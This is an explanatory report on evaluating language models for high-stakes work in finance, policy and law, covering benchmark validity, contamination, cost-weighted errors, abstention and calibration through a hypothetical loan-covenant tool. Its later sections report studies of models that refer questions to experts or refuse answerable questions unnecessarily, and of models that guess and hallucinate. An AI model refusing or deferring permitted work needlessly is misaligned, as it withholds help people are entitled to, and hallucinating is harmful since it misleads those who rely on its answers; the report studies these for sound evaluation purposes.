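# Trustworthy evaluation of large language models in finance, policy and law

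## What does it mean to evaluate a language model for high-stakes use?

Evaluating a language model for high-stakes use means gathering evidence on whether a particular system built on the model does a particular job well enough when its errors can seriously harm someone. Banks, law firms, courts and public agencies use language models to pull figures out of contracts, search case law, translate statements and summarise files. The people who act on the output usually cannot check all of it, so they depend on tests run beforehand. Those tests must address a narrower and harder question than the public rankings through which most people hear about new models.

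### Models, benchmarks and systems

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. *DICE* (Shrivastava, 2025) traces the idea to the n-gram models of 1948, which worked from short runs of neighbouring words. Today's models are neural networks with up to trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set these numbers by training the network on a very large body of text, and then train it further to follow instructions. Most models choose each piece partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Models also produce false statements as fluently as true ones. A hallucination is a statement or citation that a model presents as fact without any basis.

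A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, compares a benchmark to a school exam. The dataset is the question paper, often with an answer key, the metric is the grading scale, and the evaluator is the teacher who marks the answers. The well-known benchmark MMLU has multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics, so a short program can count the answers that match the key. Open-ended answers need a human marker or a judge model, a second language model that grades the first.

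*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, uses "evaluation" to mean a single set of tasks. It notes that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing. The wider sense is more useful for banks and courts, because any one set of tasks leaves out most of what they need to know.

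The difference between a model and a system matters more. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions. They found 83 for "AI system" and related terms but only 43 for "AI model", and many left the border between the two unclear. Their own proposal is simple enough to use: a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture (the layout of the calculations), and a system consists of a model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. IMDA lists the usual additions:

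- a system prompt, meaning standing instructions to the model
- filters that screen what goes in and what comes out
- a document search that fetches relevant passages for the model to work from

Any of these can spoil an answer. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) points out that a document search can return passages that resemble the question but do not bear on it, and a strong model will then write a confident but unsupported answer. IMDA warns that an application can also give the right answer after fetching irrelevant documents, so that the correct output hides a fault. An evaluator therefore has to name the system under test, which is everything that produces the answer: the model, prompts, document search, tools, settings and any human step included in the test.

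The boundary between model and application also affects who is held responsible. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the underlying model because components of their application had led the model to produce the material. The opposite problem arose in Italy in 2023, when the data protection authority restricted ChatGPT as a service, although the personal data at issue may already have become part of the underlying model.

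Validation means gathering evidence that a particular system is fit for a particular use, then making a decision based on it. For Payzun and colleagues, who work at the financial services firm Prometeia, that decision is approval, conditional approval or rejection, and a benchmark score is only one input. The US standards institute NIST, in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), likewise asks for evidence that a system can meet an organisation's goals while keeping negative effects small. Practice has lagged behind, and AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) called for a shift from testing the safety of models to testing the reliability of whole applications. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the pilot paired 17 organisations that were deploying such applications with 16 specialist testing firms.

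### What makes a use high-stakes

A use is high-stakes when an error can seriously harm a person's finances, rights, liberty or access to services, or an institution's soundness. The definition depends on consequences rather than technology. An internal office assistant and a system that helps assess creditworthiness may run on the same model, but only the second can cause an applicant to be denied a loan.

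The stakes of a decision depend on how severe its consequences are, whether they can be reversed, how many people they affect, and whether those people can contest the result. Governments already classify AI uses by similar criteria. Under Article 7 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission must weigh several factors before it adds a use to the Act's high-risk category, including the intensity of the harm, its reach across many people or one particular group, whether people can reasonably opt out, how easily the outcome can be corrected, and whether existing law offers effective redress. Under the same Article, an outcome that damages health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible.

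Canada turns similar factors into a score. Federal departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire whose 65 risk questions carry up to 169 points. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts a project on one of four levels, from little or no impact to very high impact. Questions about effects on people, including how long a decision lasts and whether anyone can undo it, carry up to 52 points, and questions about data carry up to 55. A high score can therefore reflect sensitive data as much as harmful errors, so the tool covers a broader range of risks than the definition above.

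In the United States, OMB, the president's budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025, which defines a federal agency's use of AI as "high-impact" if the output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights, safety or access to credit. A use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, from OPM, the federal personnel office, explains that merely having a person in the loop does not exempt a use, but that an output generally stops being a principal basis when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the work.

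It seems safer for an evaluator to judge how high the stakes are before counting any safeguards, because the evaluator also has to test whether those safeguards work. Canada, by contrast, allows a project with strong enough safeguards to deduct 15% from its raw risk score.

These government schemes focus mainly on the people and organisations subject to a decision. In finance, a system's errors can also harm the institution that runs it, and a bank that misjudges enough loans endangers its depositors too, which is why the definition mentions soundness.

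One use from each field shows how the factors combine:

- **Finance.** Institutions already use language models to extract information for credit and lending, according to Payzun and colleagues. A misread income figure can lead to an unjustified refusal. The applicant can appeal, if the bank gives the reason.
- **Policy.** OMB presumes that machine translation is high-impact when it directly informs an agency's decision. A mistranslated date can sink a claim for benefits, and an applicant who cannot read the language of the file is badly placed to notice.
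- **Law.** A lawyer asks a model to find precedents and draft a court filing. The other side can look up a hallucinated case, but the client, who stands to lose the most, usually has no means of checking.

Policy work also includes drafting and comparing the rules themselves. *PolicyLLM* (2026) describes this as requiring factual knowledge, reasoning about context and judgment about values. An answer key can cover the facts, but reasonable experts may differ on the rest.

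### An example: the loan-agreement tool

A hypothetical case helps illustrate the choices in an evaluation. A bank has lent money to a company under an agreement that contains covenants, which are promises the borrower must keep during the loan, such as holding its debt below a stated multiple of its yearly earnings or selling no major asset without the bank's consent. Credit officers check these terms at regular intervals. The work is slow because agreements are long, define words such as "earnings" differently, and are amended over the years.

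The bank is considering a tool for the first reading. The tool takes the agreement with all amendments, the borrower's latest accounts and reports, and a credit officer's question about one term. A document search finds the relevant clauses, and a language model compares them with the borrower's figures. The tool returns "breach", "no breach" or a referral to the officer, along with the clause and the reasoning. The referral is a form of abstention, which means declining to answer or passing the question to a person. It matters when an amendment is missing or the accounts are out of date, because neither definite answer would then have enough support. The officer reads the output and decides what the bank does next.

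Suppose the tool returns "no breach" when the borrower has broken a term, and the officer closes the file. The bank goes on lending to a company that may be in trouble, and loses time in which it could have asked for more security, renegotiated the loan or demanded repayment. It may also set aside too little money against a loss. Nobody is likely to complain, because nothing visible has happened. OMB's account of AI risk includes this kind of case, where an application "silently declines to take an action" and no one realises that a decision took place.

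A wrong "breach" is easier to see, and the harm it does depends on whether the officer checks it. If the officer rereads the clause and redoes the calculation, the bank loses only an hour of work, but if the officer trusts the tool, the bank may freeze a credit line or demand early repayment from a borrower that kept its promises. The borrower may then struggle to pay wages and suppliers, and a default notice from one bank can trigger default clauses in its loans from others. The borrower can dispute the finding, since it has the same agreement and knows its own accounts, but it may run out of cash before the dispute ends. The bank may lose the customer and face a claim for damages.

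Either error can spread. A human officer who misreads an amended definition gets one or a few files wrong, but a tool with the same weakness may repeat the mistake in every agreement with a similar amendment.

The bank also has to decide whether to test the tool alone or together with the officer who uses it. Testing the tool alone measures how often its answers are wrong, while including the officer measures how many of those wrong answers the officer misses, which is closer to what the bank and the borrower care about. Including the officer costs more, and it only works if officers take as much time and care in the test as they normally do at work.

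### Who relies on the result

Several parties will use the result of such a test, and they do not need the same thing from it.

| Party | In the loan example | Decision that the result informs |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model, and the software firm that built the tool around it | What to repair, whether to release it, what to promise customers |
| Deploying institution | The bank | Whether to use the tool, for which agreements and with what checks |
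| Evaluator | The bank's validation team or an outside testing firm | Whether to recommend approval, conditional approval or rejection |
| Supervisor or court | The banking supervisor, or a judge in a dispute with the borrower | Whether the bank took enough care, and what it must change or pay |
| Affected person | The borrower, its owners and its staff | Whether to accept the outcome or contest it |

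Developers have a commercial interest in benchmark results. Shrivastava notes that they use benchmarks to guide their own work and to encourage others to adopt their models. The 2025 paper *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* cites earlier work in which developers and regulators use evaluations to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, while adopters use them to judge whether it can take over specific tasks. The bank must set its own acceptance threshold, which is the result, fixed before testing, that a system must reach to be approved. IMDA rejects a universal baseline and leaves this decision to each organisation.

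One organisation can hold several of these roles. The EU AI Act separates the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it under its own authority. A bank that builds the loan tool for its own use is both. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recognises that evaluators may also work for the developer, the deploying institution or a third party. Outsiders have less reason to be lenient but often have less access, and may have to judge the tool only by its answers to their questions. NAAIMES recommends that every evaluator specify the evaluation's purpose before testing begins. The borrower will probably never see the test report and depends on the others to have read it critically.

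The subject divides into three questions. The first is how testing for a particular use differs from benchmarking. *FinRiskAtlas* (2026), a study from Ant International and three Chinese universities, compared 33 model configurations on eleven operations in financial review. The rankings for different operations agreed only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.42, where 1 means the same order. A model chosen for its financial knowledge could score up to 18 points below the best available model on a single operation. A high score may therefore mislead the bank even when the benchmark is about finance, which raises the problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

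The second question is who is accountable for the evaluation: who runs it, who can challenge it, who accepts the remaining risk, and what the law requires of each. The third is what evaluators must write down. If the bank approves the loan tool, it assumes that future agreements will resemble those in the test, that the model will stay the same and that officers will keep reading the clauses. Unless someone records these assumptions and the evidence for them, the bank may keep relying on the approval long after an assumption has failed.

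## Why does a high benchmark score not show that a system is fit for use?

A benchmark score is usually the average mark that one model earned on one set of items. A bank that approves a system because of its score is concluding that the system will also work on other documents, for officers who took no part in the test, and in later decisions. That conclusion may be right, but it depends on further premises, any of which could be false.

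### The argument from score to approval

Educational testing has the same problem, since people use exam marks to predict how someone will do elsewhere. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply a theory from that field to machine learning. In this theory, validity is a property of the conclusion drawn from a score, not of the test itself, so the same score can support one conclusion but not another. They write the argument as M ∧ A → I, meaning that measurements M and assumptions A together imply the inference I. An evaluator states the inference, lists the assumptions it needs, collects evidence for and against each, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. For example, if the loan tool reads original agreements well and amended ones badly, the bank could approve it for original agreements only.

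The most modest inference from a benchmark score is that the model will perform similarly on new items of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify this inference: the test items are independent of the model (for instance, nobody trained the model on them), they are drawn independently from a single source, and there are enough of them. Weaker conditions can suffice, but the evaluator may then need more items for the same precision.

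Suppose the vendor of the loan tool reports that the underlying model scored 92% on a public benchmark of questions about financial contracts. Even if the model would score 92% on new questions of that kind, the bank needs four more beliefs before it can approve the tool:

1. The questions measure the ability to interpret contract terms, and not something else that happens to raise the mark.
2. The ability carries over to the bank's own agreements and to the questions its officers ask.
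3. The model behaves the same way inside the tool, with its document search and prompts, as it did in the benchmark.
4. Good answers from the tool lead officers to good decisions.

The bank's uncertainty grows with each belief it has to rely on. If it were 90% sure of each of the four beliefs, and they were independent, it would be only about 66% sure that all four were true.

### Construct validity

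A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers measure things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. One part of construct validity is content validity, which requires the items to cover every important aspect of the ability. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchBrowser* that a "poetry" benchmark may contain no haiku. Their search tool takes a plain-language description of a use and finds matching items across more than 20 collections of benchmarks. A credit officer could use a similar tool to look for questions about amended definitions. If it found none, the officer would have a reason to discount the 92%.

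Benchmark designers often leave such matters open. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 articles that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, drawn from 46,114 articles at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed the full set to 2,189, and a language model screened these down to 522. A team of 29 experts read those and selected the final 445, recording the ability under test, the tasks, the scoring and the claims for each.

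Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of ideas like "harmlessness" often are. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Evidence that the benchmark had construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the articles.

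The choice of items can unintentionally distort a test. In 12.3% of cases, the designers used only data that were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to work with. A good result on that exam does not predict how a model will handle harder numbers. A benchmark built from tidy sample contracts could overstate a model's ability in the same way. A test can also measure skills it was not meant to measure. Structured answers were required in 21.1% of the benchmarks, and a model that reads a contract correctly may still lose marks for a misplaced bracket.

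These counts are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review may also miss benchmarks from companies and specialist venues, which matter in finance and law. A test can also be good even if the article describing it omits the evidence, but the test's users then have to supply that evidence themselves.

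Construct validity also includes convergent and discriminant validity, which concern how results on different tests relate. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability give similar results, so a model that does well on one mathematics benchmark should do well on another. Discriminant validity means that results on tests of different abilities are less similar. If scores on mathematics benchmarks correlate as strongly with geography scores as with one another, the benchmarks give no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

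Kearns (2025) checked this statistically in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis that appeared as a preprint in February 2026. The thesis used the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 groups of tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Models that did well on one group tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size.

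The standard method for such data is factor analysis, which treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error term. Here it gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tests had in common and rose with the number of parameters. Much of what looks like a specific skill may therefore reflect a language model's size. Kearns proposed a different statistical model, in which size influences the abilities and the abilities influence the scores along an S-shaped curve. This gave two large factors instead of one, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variation. But a version with the curve and without the size term gave almost the same factors, so the curve probably explains most of the change.

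Kearns also used the new model to predict scores on task groups left out of the analysis. It beat an existing method on 12 of the 19 groups, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). The tasks were all multiple-choice and rather artificial. The thesis therefore offers a way to look for separate abilities rather than an established list of them. A bank assessing one tool cannot repeat the analysis, which requires scores from many models. The bank can still ask whether the contract benchmark's designers compared it with other contract tests and with unrelated tests.

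### Contamination and secret tests

Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out, which violates the condition that the items be independent of the model. This can happen even when developers act in good faith, because they train on huge collections of public text. Bean and colleagues describe a slower variant in which developers keep adjusting their methods to a popular benchmark until the methods suit that benchmark in particular. When researchers tested models on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, performance dropped significantly, which probably indicates contamination.

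The obvious remedy is to keep the test secret. But answer keys contain mistakes, and outsiders cannot find them without seeing the test, so they have to trust whoever holds it.

In its July 2026 road map for the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), NIST (2026) offers to act as a neutral third party that tests models on data their developers have not seen. Data providers submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and NIST measures how well leading models perform on it. Developers submit models voluntarily and learn how they compare with others. NIST publishes each model's name and score with a measure of uncertainty, but not the data. Outsiders can therefore see the results and the scoring method, but they still have to rely on NIST for the quality of the items.

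The programme started with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases as capacity allows. The first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and events in video, and according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the initial focus is on models that process images as well as text. NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on these tasks should not be expected to resemble results on new data and tasks. Blind data guard against contamination but do not make the test resemble a bank's work.

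A bank can get some of the same protection by testing a tool on its own private loan agreements. These are less likely to be in training data than agreements that companies have published, unless the bank has already given them to a vendor that trains on customers' files. The bank also has to limit how often the tool's builders see their score. If they see it after every adjustment, they can gradually fit the tool to the secret test set without seeing its items.

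### From the benchmark to the bank's own work

Even a clean test of the right ability covers only some of the situations in which people will use a system. Payzun and colleagues call benchmarks "sampling instruments, not complete validation environments". A benchmark tests a model on a sample of known kinds of task, and a bank's documents, local terminology, mix of languages and reporting templates may all lie outside that sample.

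A finance benchmark narrows the gap but doesn't close it. FinanceBench, for example, provides company filings and questions about them. Payzun and colleagues object that such tests still turn financial work into fixed items with reference answers, whereas staff ask ambiguous questions and work from incomplete evidence. In the loan example, the benchmark might pair one clause with one clear question, while a credit officer might ask whether the borrower is "still fine on debt" when three amendments are on file and the latest accounts are missing. The right response may be a referral, which would count as wrong if the answer key contained only "breach" and "no breach".

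The bank can test whether the ability carries over by drawing a sample of its own past agreements, including awkward ones, and having experienced officers determine the right answers. This is expensive, and the bank may have few past agreements for a new kind of loan.

### The model inside the system

The vendor's 92% belongs to the model, while the bank is buying a tool. Payzun and colleagues argue that no financial institution should approve a system for production on benchmark performance alone, and they organise the necessary evidence under five "pillars":

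- **Data:** the quality, relevance and privacy of the test data and of the documents that the system searches.
- **Model design:** whether the choice of model, search method, prompts and escalation rules suits the task.
- **Performance:** correctness, grounding in the documents, consistency and behaviour under uncertainty.
- **Model use and governance:** regulation, human oversight, version control and monitoring.
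- **IT architecture and implementation:** security, speed, and behaviour under heavy load or when an outside service fails.

The pillars are separate assessments, not stages, so strong performance does not make up for poor security. The loan tool could read clauses perfectly and still be of little use if its search index held agreements that the bank had since replaced.

They also distinguish four levels of evidence, based on how much of the system the evaluator can see. The examples here apply these levels to the loan tool.

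| Level | What the evaluator examines | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome ("black box") | The question and the final answer | "No breach" when the borrower has broken the term |
| Partial trace ("grey box") | Also the passages found, confidence signals and logs | A correct answer that rests on a superseded clause |
| Full trace ("white box") | Every step, including calls to other software and the values in them | A calculation that used last year's debt figure |
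| Replay | The same case again, with one component changed | A search failure, if the model answers correctly once it has the right clause |

Replay helps the bank decide what to fix. If the model fails even when given the right clause, the bank may need a different model or prompt, and improving the search would be wasted effort. A bank that buys the tool from a vendor may have to negotiate for the access replay requires, because the final answer alone only allows evaluation at the outcome level.

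*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* is a position paper by practitioners, based on their experience of validating systems in financial institutions. It reports no experiment, no count of how often each failure occurs and no comparison between institutions that follow its scheme and those that don't. Its five pillars are best read as a checklist of what to examine. An institution still has to decide how much evidence each pillar needs and what counts as good enough when some errors are far more serious than others.

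*Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) used a common procedure to compare open models on their scores, speed, memory use and whether a program could extract their answers. It found that the model with the highest score need not be the most practical choice, and that the prompts and the mix of benchmarks affected the conclusions. Some models did poorly partly because the standard extraction program missed answers that a more lenient one could recover. These results apply to a particular set of models and machines, but they show that the software used with the models can change which one looks best.

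### From answers to decisions

The bank wants its officers to make better decisions, so they must be able to tell when the tool is wrong. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) audited 16 common benchmarks and found none that scored how well a model helps a user verify its output. Only one, τ-bench, gave any weight to whether the user can steer the process. Some benchmarks prompt a model to write out its reasoning, but the audit gave no credit for this because they do not evaluate whether the reasoning helps the user. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would not fill this gap. The audit is small, and because it examined benchmarks rather than models, it does not show that models are bad at supporting verification.

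NIST's programme on Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) involves people in testing AI applications. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) describe a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The three scenarios were everyday tasks, namely discussing a television series without spoilers, planning a meal and planning a trip. Some of these stand in for more serious risks. A leaked plot twist, for example, represents a leak of private information. NIST used three kinds of test. In model testing, it gave the application a prepared set of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, and in field testing, people used it much as they would in ordinary life.

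NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. The field-testing score combines expert labels with users' opinions, so the fairest comparison uses the expert labels alone:

| Application | Prepared prompts | Field testing, expert labels | Field testing, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 3.06 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.58 | 4.29 |
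| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.56 | 2.80 |

Two applications looked riskier with real users than with prepared prompts, and the third looked safer. A bank therefore cannot correct a benchmark result by subtracting a standard amount to account for real use. However, the figures are only examples, and the prepared sets had only three to eight prompts per scenario. Larger sets might have come closer to the field results.

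NIST's Mark Przybocki said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that "a single number to characterize the level of performance is often insufficient." ARIA, NIST's evaluation program, does not certify products. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual that sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation.

### Scoring the benchmarks themselves

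*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk that a benchmark will mislead the people who rely on it, much as engineers assess the risk that an aircraft part will fail. It examines 26 benchmarks and lists 57 "failure modes", or ways a benchmark could give its users faulty information for a decision, along with 196 measures against them. Its scoring system, BenchRisk, awards points for the risk that a benchmark's designers have removed.

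Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1, and its risk is the product of the two. One failure mode is that developers can run the benchmark as often as they like, which has a severity of 0.8 and so a starting risk of 0.8. The safety benchmark AILuminate restricts such runs. BenchRisk credits this with cutting the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and AILuminate earns 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a reasoning benchmark without the restriction, earns none. BenchRisk adds up the points and converts them to a scale from 0 to 100 on five dimensions:

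- comprehensiveness, or how well the items cover the stated scope
- intelligibility, or whether users understand the result
- consistency, or whether repeated measurements agree
- correctness, or freedom from bias in the result
- longevity, or how long the benchmark stays informative

Longevity was the weakest dimension for most benchmarks. AILuminate scored 75 and the private version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI scored 52, but no other benchmark exceeded 28. MMLU scored 11 and GSM8K scored 5. McGregor and colleagues attribute this mainly to the benchmarks' purpose, since academic researchers publish their data so that others can repeat the work. Publication also makes contamination more likely. Coverage was another common weakness, as 16 of the 26 benchmarks had no safeguard against defining a task more broadly than the benchmark could cover.

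BenchRisk's numbers are expert estimates. When five of its authors separately scored one benchmark, their agreement was moderate. AILuminate, which had the highest overall score, shares an author with BenchRisk, and AILuminate's authors entered its scores before the BenchRisk team confirmed them. BenchRisk's list of failure modes is probably more useful to a bank than its ranking. An officer reading the vendor's 92% could use the list to ask, for example, whether developers had access to the answers and whether the report gives any uncertainty. Even a perfect BenchRisk score would make only the benchmark more trustworthy, and would not show whether the loan tool does the bank's job.

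### When a general score is informative

Benchmarks became popular for good reasons. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace them to the US defence research agency DARPA, which had funded ambitious AI projects and found it hard to tell whether they were making progress. In the late 1980s it adopted a system of shared problems, public training data and unseen test data, so that rival methods faced the same test. Benchmarks still let people compare methods this way. They also cost little to reuse, and people outside the developer can repeat a public one. Payzun and colleagues criticise benchmarks but recommend them for comparing models and for initial screening.

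The overlap between abilities complicates Kearns's analysis but helps with screening. If scores on different tasks tend to rise together, a model that does badly almost everywhere is unlikely to excel at reading loan agreements. A low general score is therefore a fair reason to drop a candidate, once someone has checked that the answer format did not cause it. A high score is weaker evidence, because a model can be strong in general and still fail on the one operation the bank needs. The rankings in *FinRiskAtlas* agree only loosely, which suggests that such failures are common within finance.

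Scores are most informative when the gap between two models is large compared with the uncertainty, both were tested under the same conditions, and the test items are new and resemble the intended work. They help a buyer little once most models score near the maximum. On MNIST, an old test of recognising handwritten digits, the best methods reach about 99.87%, so a further gain would hardly matter to a buyer.

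For the loan tool, the bank could use a public contract benchmark to cut a dozen candidate models to three or four. It makes sense to keep several because the model with the highest score may not work best with the tool's search and prompts. The bank would then build a version of the tool with each remaining model and test each version on the bank's own agreements, with its own officers.

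## What counts as good enough when some errors cost far more than others?

Once the bank has tested several versions of the loan tool on its own agreements, it has to choose one or decide that none will do. The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. But accuracy gives every error the same weight, which is unsuitable when one mistake wastes an hour and another loses a loan. A useless system can also score highly. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app for detecting skin cancer that claims 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well while missing every case. Similarly, if only 2% of the bank's questions concern a real breach, a tool that always answers "no breach" is 98% accurate.

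### Expected loss

The usual remedy is to put a cost on each type of error and add up the results:

expected loss = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + fₙcₙ

Here f is how often a type of error occurs and c is what it costs. Referrals belong in the sum too, because someone has to be paid to handle them.

Suppose the bank tries two versions of the tool on 1,000 questions. A wrong answer costs $20,000 on average, and a lawyer charges $300 to settle a referred question. These figures and all those for the loan tool below are invented.

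| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 950 | 880 |
| Wrong | 50 | 10 |
| Referred to a lawyer | 0 | 110 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 88% |
| Cost of wrong answers | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of referrals | $0 | $33,000 |
| Total cost | $1,000,000 | $233,000 |

A is more accurate but costs over four times as much. A makes 40 more mistakes than B, and B's referrals cost $33,000, so A is cheaper only if a mistake costs less than $33,000 / 40 = $825. A bank can therefore prefer B without knowing whether a mistake costs $10,000 or $50,000.

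Differences in cost between errors matter more. Suppose a missed breach costs $50,000 and a false report of a breach costs $5,000. If 5 of A's 50 errors are missed breaches and the other 45 are false reports, A costs $475,000. If all 10 of B's errors are missed breaches, B costs $533,000 including referrals, so A is cheaper after all. The bank therefore has to count the two kinds of error separately.

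Models with similar error rates can differ in how severe their errors are. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) rated the answers of 21 open-weight models to 10,000 questions on a severity scale from 0 to 4. In 85 of the 210 pairs of models, the error rates were within five percentage points of each other but the patterns of severity were clearly different. Fabrications made up 39% of high-severity errors, and retrieval errors made up 71% of low-severity ones.

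When evaluators can only guess what an error costs in money, they can rank errors by severity instead. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) covers a legal task in which a model must identify how a later court treated a precedent. Its scale runs from 1 for a neutral citation to 5 for an invalidated precedent, so confusing those two counts far more than confusing two similar negative labels. Averaging these scores still treats the step from 1 to 2 as being as bad as the step from 4 to 5.

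### When to refer a question

B's advantage comes from abstaining, which earns no credit under ordinary accuracy. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that marking "I don't know" as wrong rewards guessing, since a guess may be right. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

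Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for errors and telling the model the size of the deduction. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model is right with probability p, answering earns it p − (1 − p)L points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). Answering therefore raises the expected score only above 75% confidence when the penalty is 3, and only above 90% when it is 9. They tested this on four models that were then at the frontier, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four scored below zero at both penalties, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

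Referral costs money, however, and the lawyer can also be wrong. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical paper, derives a rule that allows for both. Let q be the probability that the tool is right, L the cost of an error, c the cost of a review and r the chance that an error remains after it. Accepting the answer costs (1 − q)L on average and reviewing it costs c + rL, so review is cheaper when

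q < 1 − r − c/L

At the bank's prices, and with a lawyer who never makes mistakes, the tool should refer every question on which it is less than 98.5% likely to be right. If the lawyer leaves an error in 1% of cases, the cut-off falls to 97.5%. If an error cost only $1,000, the cut-off would be 70% even with a perfect lawyer, so no single cut-off suits every question. B would stay cheaper than A until the lawyer got about 35% of the referred questions wrong.

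A system can also refer questions to experts too often. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) describes tests in which models could answer alone or give up points to consult an expert of stated accuracy. The models sometimes consulted the expert even when doing so was certain to lower their score.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which called for a refusal. Models earned one point for a right answer or a justified refusal, lost two for an unnecessary refusal, and lost more for a wrong answer if its consequences were worse. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for the older GPT-5. But it refused only 62% of the questions that called for a refusal, compared with GPT-5's 80%, and its overall score was slightly lower (0.730 against 0.735,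 where 1 is the best possible). All four models tested with a reasoning mode gave more right answers and fewer justified refusals when it was switched on. The ranking of the 20 models was fairly stable for refusal penalties between 0.5 and 4, but changed substantially at penalties of 16 or more. A bank with few unanswerable questions would probably gain less from a cautious model than this benchmark suggests.

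### Calibration

The referral rule requires a probability, and the tool's own confidence is only a substitute for it. Calibration is how closely the two match. When a well-calibrated tool reports 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time. To check this, evaluators group answers by reported confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. The Brier score instead averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a wrong answer, the squared difference is 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.36 at 60%.

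Poor calibration can be expensive. Suppose the loan tool reports 99% confidence on answers that are right 90% of the time. These answers clear the 98.5% cut-off, so nobody reviews them, and each carries an expected loss of $2,000 that a $300 review could prevent. Lonkar recommends checking calibration separately for critical items and at the level of the decision, because high confidence in each word of a clause does not mean high confidence in "no breach".

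A badly calibrated tool may still give its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. If it reported 70% confidence whenever it was right and 60% whenever it was wrong, its numbers would be misleading, but a cut-off of 65% would catch every error. *Chinese Decision* (2026) reports a milder case among three models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. The largest had a higher calibration error but was the best at ranking its mistakes below its correct answers. When each model abstained on the 20% of hard decisions it was least confident about, accuracy on the rest was 94.7% for the largest and 92.5% for the smallest. A bank can use such a ranking if it sets the cut-off on one set of its own questions and checks it once on another. It should also report how many questions the tool answered, because a tool that refers nearly every question to a person will make few mistakes.

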